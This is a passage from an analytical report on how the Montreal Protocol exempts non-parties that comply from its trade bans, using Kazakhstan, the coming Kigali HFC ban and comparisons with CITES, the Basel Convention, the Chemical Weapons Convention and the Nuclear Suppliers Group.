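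Kazakhstan's own figures for the following years suggest that the ban did little to limit its supply. The table compares its HCFC consumption, in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential, with the treaty's limit. The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/14*.

| Year | Consumption | Treaty limit | Joined the Beijing Amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 90.75 | 9.9 | no |
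| 2012 | 21.36 | 9.9 | no |
| 2013 | 83.32 | 9.9 | no |
| 2015 | 12.1 | 3.95 | yes |
| 2016 | 5.0 | 3.95 | yes |

The amount for 2011 comes to 1,650 actual tonnes if it was all HCFC-22, or 825 if it was all HCFC-141b, which does twice as much damage to ozone per tonne. Either figure is far more than the 105 tonnes that the three exporters had reported for 2009.

The decisions on Kazakhstan do not identify the suppliers. Some suppliers may have thought that the ban no longer applied after Kazakhstan joined the Copenhagen Amendment in June 2011, although the parties had decided in 2003 that a developed country needed to join the Beijing Amendment as well. Some of the chemicals may also have come lawfully from the shrinking number of countries still outside the Beijing Amendment.

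The parties seem to have lost track of Kazakhstan's status. In October 2013, when Kazakhstan had still not joined the Beijing Amendment, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/12* warned the country that if its excess consumption continued, the parties might consider "actions available under Article 4", such as cutting off its supply of HCFCs. Under the rule the parties had restated a year earlier, Article 4 already required every party to the amendment to cut off that supply. The warning was standard language for a party in breach, and the parties probably copied it without considering that Kazakhstan also counted as a non-party for HCFCs.

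Kazakhstan could not have qualified for an exemption in these years because it consumed about nine times its HCFC limit in 2011 and exceeded its methyl bromide limit of zero in 2011 and 2013. None of the decisions mentions a request after 2005, so the parties never had to refuse one.

Joining allowed Kazakhstan to trade HCFCs lawfully after September 2014 even though it was still over the limit, because the treaty's compliance procedure gives a party time to return to compliance. The parties accepted a plan with yearly targets. When Kazakhstan missed its targets for 2015 and 2016, they noted a revised plan that allowed 7.5 weighted tonnes a year from 2017 to 2019, almost twice the treaty's limit. A non-party with the same figures would have failed the test in Article 4(8), which requires "full compliance" and does not allow for plans to return to it.

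Kazakhstan's consumption fell after it joined, from 83.32 weighted tonnes in 2013 to 5.0 in 2016. Membership was only one possible cause, because the recovery plan began at about the same time and outside funding for HCFCs was under discussion.

### The last countries join

*Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2013) records that 192 of the Montreal Protocol's 197 parties had ratified the Beijing Amendment by 25 October 2013. Marco González, the head of the Secretariat, told the Bangkok meeting that the five countries that had still not ratified every amendment should do so quickly to avoid trade sanctions.

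Kazakhstan and Mauritania were two of the five, so at most three of the seven countries exempted in 2012 were still outside the amendment when their exemptions expired. Any that were could face the ban again from the end of October. All seven had joined by 1 November 2014, when only Mauritania had not (Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties to the Vienna Convention*, 2014).

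Mauritania was not among the seven. It could have protected itself with a declaration in early 2013, but only until the Bangkok meeting ended. For at least the following year it was a non-party with no exemption, and parties could not lawfully sell it HCFCs. There is no finding against any exporter for doing so, which could mean that Mauritania bought no HCFCs, had stocks, or had suppliers that did not report. It ratified before the end of 2014, which made membership of the amendment universal.

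Membership of the amendments is no longer quite universal. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists 198 parties to the Protocol but 197 to each of the first four amendments. On those figures, one country that joined the Protocol later is a non-party for HCFCs and could use the standing procedure of 2012.

### The HFC ban due in 2033

The exemption may next be needed for HFCs. The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2024), requires each party to ban HFC imports from any "State not Party to this Protocol" and HFC exports to such states.

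The amendment entered into force in 2019, but its changes to Article 4 were not to take effect until 1 January 2033, or later if fewer than seventy countries had ratified it by then. Far more than seventy have ratified it, and the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal* now gives 1 January 2033 as the date.

The ban will cover only the chemicals. The amendment adds HFCs to the paragraphs of Article 4 on technology and subsidies but not to those on products, so a non-party could still sell air conditioners filled with HFCs to parties. For a country that makes such equipment, losing access to imported refrigerant may matter more than losing the right to export refrigerant.

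The 2003 argument over the meaning of "State not party" should not recur. Article 2J limits both the production and the consumption of HFCs, so governments will not have to decide which of two amendments counts. Developing countries will also be unable to argue that their limits are not yet in effect, because even the group with the latest deadlines starts in 2028.

The Kigali Amendment had 169 ratifications on 7 November 2025 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/17*, 2025). By October 2026, 175 countries with more than 92 per cent of the world's population had ratified it (Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*, 2026). A month later the total was 176 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). The Ozone Secretariat had hoped for universal ratification by the parties' November 2026 meeting.

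The 22 countries still missing include Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Qatar, Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Yemen, along with small states such as Monaco and Dominica. Six others among the 22 have previously asked to trade as compliant non-parties. Guyana, Myanmar, Sudan and Suriname applied in 1993, Kazakhstan and Sudan applied in 2003, and Ukraine submitted the documents for the 2004 concession.

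An exemption would be much harder for some of these countries to obtain than for others. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan count as developed countries, so in 2033 they would have to be 70 per cent below their HFC baselines. If the parties follow their practice of 2012, most developing countries would need to be only 10 per cent below theirs.

Applicants will also need figures for years that have already passed. The baseline uses HFC consumption from 2011 to 2013 for developed countries and from 2020 to 2022 for most developing countries. A government that did not track its HFC imports in those years would have to estimate them, and a high estimate would make every later limit easier to meet. The parties have less reason to trust such an estimate than they had to trust the figures behind the seven exemptions of 2012, because those countries already had to report on HCFCs.

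The parties also have no procedure ready. The standing arrangement of 2012 applies only to countries outside the Beijing Amendment, so the parties would have to extend it to HFCs or write a new one. The amended exemption clause, which adds Article 2J to the test, takes effect on the same day as the ban. For a country to be exempt as soon as the ban starts, the parties would therefore have to apply the new test before it was in force. They could probably do this by adopting a decision in late 2032 that took effect on 1 January 2033, as they did with the HCFC exemptions twenty years earlier.

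There is little sign that governments are discussing any of this yet. The Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali focuses on money for developing countries, unexplained emissions of HFC-23 and the running of the treaty's institutions. In 2025, when the parties urged the remaining countries to ratify, they cited broad participation and the amendment's goals. They did not mention trade, as they had when addressing Kazakhstan in 2010. But the parties have usually waited until the last moment to decide how to treat non-parties. In 1992, 2003 and 2012 they decided at the final yearly meeting before a ban began, and in 2005 at the meeting where the previous concession expired.

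## How four other regimes treat outsiders that meet their rules

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties decide together whether an outside state complies, and their findings in 2005 and 2012 lasted until the next yearly meeting. Governments have handled compliant outsiders differently in other regimes that restrict trade. The table compares four: CITES, the convention on trade in endangered wildlife; the Basel Convention on hazardous waste; the Chemical Weapons Convention; and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports.

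| Regime | Who decides | Evidence | How long it lasts | Did the outsiders join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES | each importing country | papers from the outsider's own authorities | one shipment | most did, some after decades |
| Basel Convention | the governments that sign a separate agreement | the terms of that agreement | as long as the agreement | the United States has not |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | the exporting government | a certificate from the buyer's government | one shipment | all but four UN members had by 2018 |
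| Nuclear Suppliers Group | all members, by consensus | India's pledges and its inspection agreement | no end date | India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

### Wildlife permits from outside CITES

CITES took effect in 1975 and now covers more than 40,000 species. It bans commercial trade in wild specimens of the most threatened species, listed in Appendix I. Exporting a species listed in Appendix II requires a permit, which a country may issue only if its scientific authority advises that the export will not endanger the species' survival.

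A non-party cannot issue CITES permits, but Article X of CITES (1973) lets any party accept "comparable documentation" from it if the documents substantially conform to the convention's requirements. The importing country decides whether to accept them for each shipment, and no meeting of the parties has to find that the non-party complies with the convention as a whole.

The CITES parties have issued guidance on non-parties' export papers since 1981, partly because smugglers were routing shipments through non-parties. According to CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)*, these papers should identify the species and its origin, and carry the stamp and signature of a competent authority. They should also certify that a scientific institution has found the export harmless to the species and that the specimen was not obtained illegally.

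The resolution recommends stricter terms for species listed in Appendix I. Parties should trade wild specimens of these species with non-parties only in special cases that help the species or the individual animal, and only after consulting the CITES Secretariat.

The parties have also made the arrangement harder for non-parties to maintain. An earlier version of the resolution, reproduced in the WTO's *Matrix on Trade Measures Pursuant to Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2007), required only that the non-party's authorities be on the Secretariat's latest list, or that the importer consult the Secretariat. Under the later version, the non-party must have sent its authorities' details within the past two years, unless the Secretariat confirms that it has newer information.

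These are recommendations, but a country can make them binding in its own law. The United States, for example, requires such certifications to appear on the face of a non-party's document (J. J. Keller, *23.25 What additional information is required on a non-Party CITES document*, 2022).

These requirements cover the papers for a shipment, not the country's conduct. A non-party could document its parrot exports to Germany properly while selling other parrots to its neighbours without a permit. Many members fell short too. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures* (Andrew 1997), a study of CITES for the OECD, describes a review of the wildlife laws of 84 parties and dependent territories, of which only 15 had laws that met all of the convention's requirements.

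Kiribati, a Pacific state outside CITES, is a small exporter under this system. A company on Tarawa atoll has sold giant clams to the aquarium trade since 2009. The figures in *Aquarium products in the Pacific Islands* (Gillett 2020) add up to about $246,000 in sales over eleven years, to buyers in countries including Germany, France, Italy and the United States. The fisheries ministry issues an export permit that includes CITES approval. According to the company, the ministry designed the permit to meet American import requirements. European buyers use the same permit to apply for import permits at home.

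In 2015 the company sent 14,000 clams, its largest shipment by number, to the Marshall Islands and to Kosrae in Micronesia. Neither destination belonged to CITES, so Article X did not apply. Such a sale would also be missing from the convention's statistics, which include non-parties' trade only from the records of CITES parties that trade with them.

### Did recognised papers keep countries out of CITES?

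Andrew lists the countries and territories outside CITES in 1997 and marks the 21 that had given the Secretariat the information it wanted about their documents. The Faroe Islands, the Netherlands Antilles, and the Turks and Caicos Islands were dependent territories. Comparing the other 18 with CITES's *List of Contracting Parties* shows how many had joined by the end of 2009.

| Outside CITES in 1997 | States | Joined by the end of 2009 | Share |
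|---|---|---|---|
| Had sent the information | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Had not sent it | 33 | 26 | 79% |

The comparison leaves out Taiwan, which could not join CITES for the same reason that it could not join the ozone treaty.

The states with recognised papers joined less often, but this is only weak evidence that recognition discouraged membership by removing a reason to join, because the numbers are small and the two groups differ in other ways. For example, four of the nine that stayed out were small Pacific states (Kiribati, Niue, Tonga and Tuvalu), where running a full permit system may cost more than the trade is worth.

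Recognition could last a long time. Thirteen of the 21 still appeared in the WTO's list of recognised outsiders in 2007. So did Turkmenistan, which joined CITES only on 4 October 2024 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Accession to the CITES by Turkmenistan*, 2024), becoming the 185th party (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Haiti, Kiribati, North Korea and Tuvalu had all sent the information by 1997, and EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, still lists them as non-parties.

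A non-party whose documents are recognised still lacks some advantages of membership. According to *Trade Measures in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2000), a report by the international conservation body IUCN, only members can influence which species the convention lists, so a non-party has to produce documents for species that other governments chose.

A country cannot escape CITES trade measures by leaving the convention. The convention's standing committee recommended a ban on wildlife trade with the United Arab Emirates in 1985, and the country withdrew two years later. The ban stayed in place until the Emirates passed new wildlife laws and rejoined in 1990. Non-members with adequate papers and no record of abuse have faced much less pressure to join.

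### Basel and the American waste trade

The Basel Convention took effect in 1992, after scandals over rich countries dumping toxic waste in poor ones. Article 4(5) bans parties from trading hazardous or household waste with non-parties, but Article 11 lets them make separate agreements with non-parties if the terms are "not less environmentally sound" than the convention's own.

The governments that sign an agreement judge for themselves whether it meets this standard. They must notify the Basel Secretariat, but Article 11 does not require the other parties' approval. Agreements made before the convention entered into force for a party need only be compatible with environmentally sound waste management.

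The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990, and the Senate consented to ratification in 1992. But Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out, and the country is still not a party. It trades waste with Canada and Mexico under bilateral agreements from 1986. For waste going to recycling or other recovery, it also uses a system that the OECD adopted in March 1992, five weeks before the convention took effect.

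Under these arrangements, American exports of used lead-acid batteries to Mexico grew more than fivefold between 2004 and 2011, according to a 2013 study by the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, an agency of the three North American governments. During this period, the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air to a tenth of Mexico's. This difference shows how much latitude trading partners have when they judge for themselves whether their arrangements are "environmentally sound". It does not prove a breach of Article 11, because Basel sets no limit for lead in air.

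The exemption covers only countries that have an agreement and only the waste in that agreement. In 2019, the parties agreed to extend Basel's controls to most mixed or dirty plastic waste from January 2021. Canada made a new arrangement with the United States so that the two could keep trading this waste. Developing countries without such an arrangement could no longer lawfully buy it from American exporters, although they could still buy it from a party if both governments consented. American exporters therefore stood to gain from US membership, but so far this has not been enough to get the convention through Congress.

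### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, offers outsiders much less. It divides the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and what they are ordinarily used for.

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, to non-parties. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both some inks and mustard gas. For the convention's first three years, parties could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party if its government certified how the buyer would use them. Since April 2000, parties may not trade these chemicals with non-parties, except in weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods.

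Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene for plastics and triethanolamine for cosmetics and cleaning products. Parties may still export these to non-parties with an end-use certificate. The buyer's government must state the chemical's type, quantity and use, and the user's name and address. It must also promise that nobody will use the chemical for weapons or pass it on to another country. The parties were due to consider tighter rules after five years, but they have not agreed on a ban.

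The exporting government collects the certificate and decides whether to allow the sale. It must also declare its yearly exports of each Schedule 3 chemical, country by country, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections. The organisation can therefore see what non-parties buy from members without relying on non-parties for data.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of Article 4(8). Israel, which signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, cannot regain access to Schedule 2 chemicals by showing that it follows the rules. One likely reason is that compliance would be hard to prove. A country's CFC consumption can be estimated from production and trade figures, but showing that it has no chemical weapons requires inspections, which only members have to accept.

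The Chemical Weapons Convention started with 87 parties and had 193 by 2018. The only UN members still outside were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed. Syria joined in 2013, after thirteen years under the Schedule 2 ban, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus.

### The exemption for India

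The Nuclear Suppliers Group is not based on a treaty, so its rules are political commitments. Governments formed it after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The requirement did not apply to the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

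India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it kept part of its nuclear programme for weapons, so it could not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 condition that all its nuclear facilities be under inspection. On 6 September 2008, after a long campaign by the United States, the Group's 45 members waived the condition for India by consensus. They could then sell India nuclear equipment and fuel for civil facilities under inspection.

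The ozone exemption in Article 4(8) lets an outsider trade because it meets the same limits as members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, released India from the main condition that other buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states had to meet, in return for narrower promises.

India had promised to separate its civil reactors from its military programme and put the civil ones under permanent inspection. It had also promised to give inspectors wider access to information, to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, and not to spread technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The IAEA's board had approved India's inspection agreement a month before the waiver.

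Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that wanted firmer conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again. The final text has no expiry date or automatic cut-off. Any member that sees a problem can call for consultations, after which the members decide what to do.

### Inspections gained, or a reward for staying out?

Supporters argued that more than thirty years of isolation had neither disarmed India nor brought it into the treaty. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed the deal as a way to bring India closer to the non-proliferation system. India's plan would put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under inspection by 2014.

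Critics such as Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the gain was much smaller. Six of the 14 reactors were already under inspection or covered by earlier inspection agreements, so the plan added eight. It left another eight reactors uninspected, along with India's prototype fast breeder, a type of reactor that can produce plutonium suitable for weapons.

The critics also feared that imported fuel would help India's weapons programme indirectly. India was short of uranium, and in 2008 its power reactors ran at roughly half capacity. If foreign uranium fed the civil reactors, India could use more of its own for weapons. Inspectors could check that the imported uranium stayed in the civil reactors but had no power over how India used uranium from its own mines.

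More broadly, the critics thought it unfair that India now had most of the access to nuclear trade that countries such as Brazil and South Africa had, while keeping its weapons. Those countries had given up their nuclear weapons or their ambitions to build them and accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and access to trade was part of what they received in return.

India has largely kept its promises. The inspection agreement took effect in 2009 and the agreement on wider access in 2014, though the second agreement gives inspectors much less than the standard version does. India put the promised reactors under inspection and has not tested a weapon since 1998.

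India also received the fuel it wanted. Kazakhstan agreed to supply 5,000 tonnes of uranium for 2015 to 2019, and the Canadian company Cameco agreed to sell India about 3,200 tonnes of uranium concentrate by 2020. The reactor trade has disappointed American and French companies, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. None of the large reactors they hoped to sell has started up. Russia has done better, with four more reactors under construction at Kudankulam in southern India.

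SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that India's arsenal grew from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in early 2025. This fits the critics' fear about uranium, but Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without an exemption. Rivalry between the two countries, and India's rivalry with China, could explain much of the increase.

The waiver for India probably weakened the rule for others. China later built four more reactors in Pakistan, which is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China maintained that an agreement from before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group covered them, but the waiver made it harder for other members to object.

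India accepted more inspections, as supporters had predicted, but the critics were right that these would not constrain its weapons programme. India has also not moved any closer to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2016 it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China blocked the application, arguing that members should belong to the treaty.

### A bridge to membership or a substitute for it

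An expiry date on an exemption does not by itself lead a country to join a treaty. Colombia's 1992 exemption under the Montreal Protocol had no expiry date, yet Colombia joined within two years. Non-parties to CITES must now update their authorities' details every two years, and some have stayed outside the treaty for decades.

The more important factor is how much an outsider would still have to do to join. Belgium and the other countries that received ozone exemptions in 2005 were meeting the limits and had begun to ratify, so they had little left to do but finish ratifying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India would have to give up its arsenal to join, and an exemption limited to civil reactors could not prepare it to do that.

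The United States lies between these cases. Joining the Basel Convention would require new laws but no sacrifice comparable to India's. But existing agreements cover US trade with its neighbours and the other OECD countries, so Congress has had little reason to pass those laws. An exemption is more likely to replace membership when it gives an outsider most of the trade it wants, even if joining would require only modest changes.

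For Taiwan and dependent territories, a substitute for membership may be the only option, so the exemption is best judged by whether it holds them to the same rules as members. The European Union's condition for trade with Taiwan did this, at least on paper, by requiring full compliance with the ozone treaty's limits.

A time limit is most useful when the outsider can join and has little left to do, as in 2005. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group had given India a waiver for only one year, its members would have had to choose each year between renewing it and cutting off fuel to the reactors they had wanted India to open to inspection.

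## Why few states used the clause, and what it did to the incentive to join

Between 1992 and 2012, the parties to the Montreal Protocol exempted fifteen countries by name from the ban on trade with non-parties. Poland was exempted twice, for a total of sixteen exemptions. The table shows when each country ratified the treaty or amendment it was missing, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of Ratification* (2013). A ratification takes effect after ninety days. "Exempt for" is roughly how long each country relied on its exemption before its ratification took effect or the exemption expired.

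| Country | Year | Asked for | Got | Exempt for | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 1992 | trade while outside the treaty | exemption with no end date | 14 months | 6 December 1993 |
| Jordan | 1993 | time to ratify London | extension to the next meeting | 3 months | 12 November 1993 |
| Malta | 1993 | time to ratify London | extension to the next meeting | 6 months | 4 February 1994 |
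| Turkey | 1993 | time to ratify London | extension, continued in 1994 | 20 months | 13 April 1995 |
| Poland | 1993 | time to ratify London | extension, continued in 1994 | until 1995 or 1996 | 2 October 1996 |
| Belgium | 2005 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 7 months | 6 April 2006 |
| Poland | 2005 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 7 months | 13 April 2006 |
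| Portugal | 2005 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 8 months | 8 May 2006 |
| Tajikistan | 2005 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | until the 2006 meeting | 7 May 2009 |
| Nicaragua | 2012 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 5 weeks | 7 November 2012 |
| Chad | 2012 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 3 months | 2 January 2013 |
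| Ecuador | 2012 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 4 months | 31 January 2013 |
| Bolivia | 2012 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 10 months | 4 September 2013 |
| Bahrain | 2012 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 10 months | 25 September 2013 |
| Haiti | 2012 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 10 months | 8 October 2013 |
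| Kenya | 2012 | time to ratify Beijing | exemption to the next meeting | 10 months | 9 October 2013 |

The count of sixteen exemptions is generous because it includes the four from 1993, which extended a provisional arrangement from the year before. The parties required only later exemptions to meet the terms of Article 4(8). Without the 1993 exemptions, the total is twelve, each for a different country. It rises to fourteen with the 1994 continuation for Poland and Turkey, which cited the clause. None of these totals includes the countries that had only the provisional arrangement in 1993.

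Jordan ratified five days before the 1993 meeting opened and Nicaragua a few days before the 2012 meeting, so each needed an exemption only for the ninety days before its ratification took effect. Because Nicaragua had already ratified, the parties left it out when they expressed regret that the other states would not ratify in time.

Bolivia, Bahrain, Haiti and Kenya ratified in the eight weeks before their exemptions expired on 25 October 2013. Their ratifications took effect only in December or January, so the four countries may have counted as non-parties again for six to eleven weeks. Article 4(9) might have protected them, because its test is whether a country has "agreed to be bound", and they had. But on that reading Nicaragua would not have needed an exemption.

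### Why so few countries asked

One reason few states used the clause is that few countries soon remained wholly outside the treaty. Membership had reached 163 when the OECD reviewed the treaty's trade measures in 1997. After Colombia, no country wholly outside the treaty received an exemption of its own.

However, each amendment created new non-parties. In October 1994, 46 parties to the Protocol had not joined the London Amendment, and in November 2003, 127 had not joined the Beijing Amendment. Wide membership of the Protocol cannot explain why so few of these countries used the clause.

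Few states used the clause under the Beijing Amendment, mainly because the parties changed who counted as a non-party. Their 2003 decision, as later amended, spared developing countries the HCFC trade ban until 2013 and resolved fifteen of the twenty requests then pending. Until 2013, only developed countries could need an exemption.

Few of the developed countries outside the Beijing Amendment used the clause. There were seventeen such countries in April 2004. Six had ratified by the time the parties' temporary concession expired in December 2005, including Russia, which ratified two days before the deadline. Four others received exemptions. The remaining seven, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Greece, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, had neither ratified nor received an exemption. Greece ratified six weeks later, but Azerbaijan stayed out until August 2012 and Kazakhstan until September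 2014.

Kazakhstan would have failed the compliance test, at least in the later years. For the others, a likely reason is that the ban had little effect on them. China, the largest producer of HCFCs, joined the Beijing Amendment only in May 2010. Until its ratification took effect that August, the ban did not bind China, and a non-party could lawfully buy HCFCs there without an exemption.

Developing countries had a different, financial reason to prefer joining. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/27* (2003) states that a country had to ratify the London Amendment before it could receive anything from the Multilateral Fund. An exempt non-party therefore paid the full cost of phasing out the chemicals itself. It also had no vote when the parties tightened the limits it had to meet.

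The same decision shows that a poor country could comply without the fund's help. Armenia had kept its CFC consumption within the treaty's freeze without financial assistance, and the parties congratulated it. They also urged it to finish ratifying the London Amendment, which it did twelve days later. Armenia had little reason to keep turning down the fund's money.

The sums varied widely. Kyrgyzstan had been allotted about $1.2 million by 2005 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XVII/36*), while North Korea's total eventually reached $22.9 million (Ozone Secretariat, decision on the country's excess HCFC consumption). By 2014 the fund had provided more than $3 billion overall (UNEP).

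The one-year limit probably put off very few applicants, since the countries exempted in 2005 and 2012 expected to ratify within months. The exception is Tajikistan, whose exemption lapsed more than two years before it joined.

### What an exemption does to the reasons for joining

An exemption could weaken the trade ban as a reason to join, because it lets a non-party resume trade without becoming a member. Whether it does depends on what other benefits membership brings.

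Suppose a developing country is deciding what to do, and that each choice can be scored in the same invented units:

- Trade with the parties is worth 12.
- Phasing out the chemicals costs 10.
- The Multilateral Fund pays 8 of that cost, but only for members.
- Joining has a burden of 1, for the time it takes to pass the necessary laws and for being bound by later decisions.

The benefit of a thicker ozone layer can be left out, because one small country's choice hardly changes it.

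| Choice | With the fund | Without the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 12 − 10 + 8 − 1 = 9 | 12 − 10 − 1 = 1 |
| Comply from outside with an exemption | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Stay outside and not comply | 0 | 0 |

With the fund, joining is the best choice by a wide margin, with or without the exemption. Without the fund, the country does best to comply from outside. If the exemption were also removed, complying from outside would score −10, because the country would pay the cost of complying and still have no trade. It would then join, because joining scores 1 and the next best option scores 0.

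The top two rows both include the value of trade, so it cancels out when the country compares them. Doubling it to 24 would make compliance more attractive but would not increase the advantage of joining over an exemption. Once an exemption is available, the ban can give a country a reason to comply, but not a reason to join. Here the reason to join is the fund, which is worth 8 against a burden of 1.

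On these numbers, a rich country that complied would instead always prefer the exemption, because only members pay into the fund. In practice, most rich countries had ratified early and helped write the rules, so they presumably saw more value in membership than this example includes.

Doubt about whether the parties will grant or renew an exemption can restore the incentive to join. If the chance of an exemption is nine in ten, the expected value of trade from outside falls from 12 to 10.8 and the score for complying from outside falls to 0.8, so joining is slightly better even without the fund. If the chance is only eight in ten, complying from outside scores −0.4, which is worse than not complying. An unreliable exemption may therefore discourage a country that cannot join from complying at all.

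### Barrett on trade restrictions

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. He saw trade restrictions as one way to do this, but warned that powerful ones might lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

A ban on trade with all non-parties presses countries to join the treaty. Article 4(8) exempts non-parties that already comply, which weakens the pressure to join but keeps the pressure to comply. This does little harm to the ozone layer, since a tonne of CFC not released does the same good whether or not the country has ratified. However, the treaty loses a financial contributor if the non-party is rich, and it loses a country that would otherwise be bound by future limits.

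The exemption may also help with the two weaknesses Barrett identified. A ban is easier to defend as legitimate if an outsider can have it lifted by doing what members do, which is close to what the experts told the negotiators in 1987. The ban may also be more credible, because governments do not have to cut off a trading partner that is causing no harm. But exporters still lose business when they refuse to sell to outsiders that do not qualify for the exemption, and South Korea, Russia and the European Union all sold HCFCs to an outsider despite the ban.

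Barrett has nevertheless treated the ozone treaty as a model. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he attributes the treaty's success partly to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. He contrasts it with the Paris agreement in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which presents the trade ban as one of the ways the ozone treaty limited free riding.

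The strength of such a ban depends on which countries have joined. When only a few belong, outsiders can trade with one another and lose little. As more suppliers join, countries lose more by staying out, which leads others to join. In the example, suppose outsiders can still get half of what they need elsewhere, so that trade with the parties is worth 6 instead of 12. Complying from outside then scores −4. Joining scores −5 without the fund and 3 with it, so when the ban is weak, the fund is needed to make joining worthwhile.

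### Did the trade ban bring countries in?

Victor wrote in 1996 that the threat of trade restrictions "helps explain why so many countries have joined". He said this in passing, in a study of a different subject, and did not test it. The size of the membership needs some explanation because environmental treaties with firm obligations and enforcement have generally attracted fewer ratifications than looser ones.

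The timing of ratifications offers a rough test. The ban on trading the London Amendment's chemicals with outsiders took full effect on 10 August 1993. According to the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's table, 30 governments had ratified the amendment by 10 August 1992. Another 37 ratified it in the year before the ban took full effect, 24 in the year after, and 12 in the year after that.

This fits the idea that the ban led governments to ratify sooner. But a developing country that ratified the London Amendment in early 1993 both avoided the ban and became eligible for money from the Multilateral Fund. Australia, Austria, Portugal and Switzerland also ratified that year, although they were expected to pay into the fund. They may have ratified because of the ban, or simply because they supported the treaty.

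The Beijing Amendment is a better test, because the fund had existed for about twenty years when the HCFC ban took effect for developing countries on 1 January 2013. The table shows how many countries were outside the amendment at the start of each year and how many ratified it that year. It leaves out South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011.

| Year | Outside at the start | Ratified during the year | Share |
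|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| 2011 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 2012 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2013 (to 12 November) | 14 | 10 | 71% |

The countries still outside the amendment in 2012 had been the slowest to ratify, yet they then ratified at a much higher rate than before. The approaching ban is the obvious explanation, but the fund was also paying for HCFC projects in these years and the Secretariat was pressing for universal ratification, which may have contributed. Most of these governments had no strong objection to the amendment, so the ban probably affected when they ratified more than whether they did.

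Applicants also joined after the parties met in November 1993 and withdrew the provisional exemption from countries outside the 1987 treaty. Ten applicants had still not joined when the meeting opened. Myanmar did so a week later and Viet Nam ten weeks later, and Gabon, Mali, Comoros, Congo and Lithuania followed by the end of January 1995. Madagascar, Suriname and Laos took three to five years. Myanmar must have prepared its papers before the meeting, so it cannot have joined because it lost the exemption, although it might have joined because of the trade ban itself.

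Three applicants that had only the London Amendment left to ratify took even longer. Nicaragua ratified it in 1999, Sudan in 2002, and Serbia, on behalf of what had been Yugoslavia, in 2005. The ban on the London chemicals evidently put little pressure on them, perhaps because they used so little of these chemicals.

South Korea is a popular example of a country that joined to protect its exports. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it joined the Protocol on 27 February 1992 and the London Amendment on 10 December that year. Parties had already banned imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties, and South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, had good reason to worry that they would next ban products containing these chemicals. The dates fit that motive, but they fit equally well if the government wanted a secure supply of CFCs or expected to join anyway.

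### The case for money and cheap substitutes

China and India are the best evidence that money mattered more than the trade ban. The 1987 treaty's ban on imports from non-parties had applied to them since January 1990, and neither had joined by June 1990, when the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. China joined the Protocol and the London Amendment together in June 1991, and India did so in June 1992. Both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so losing trade with the parties would have cost them less than it cost a small importer.

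The ban may still have played some part, since the export bans were due in 1993 and both countries joined before then. But the threat of a ban had been in the treaty from the start, while the parties' offer to pay was new in 1990.

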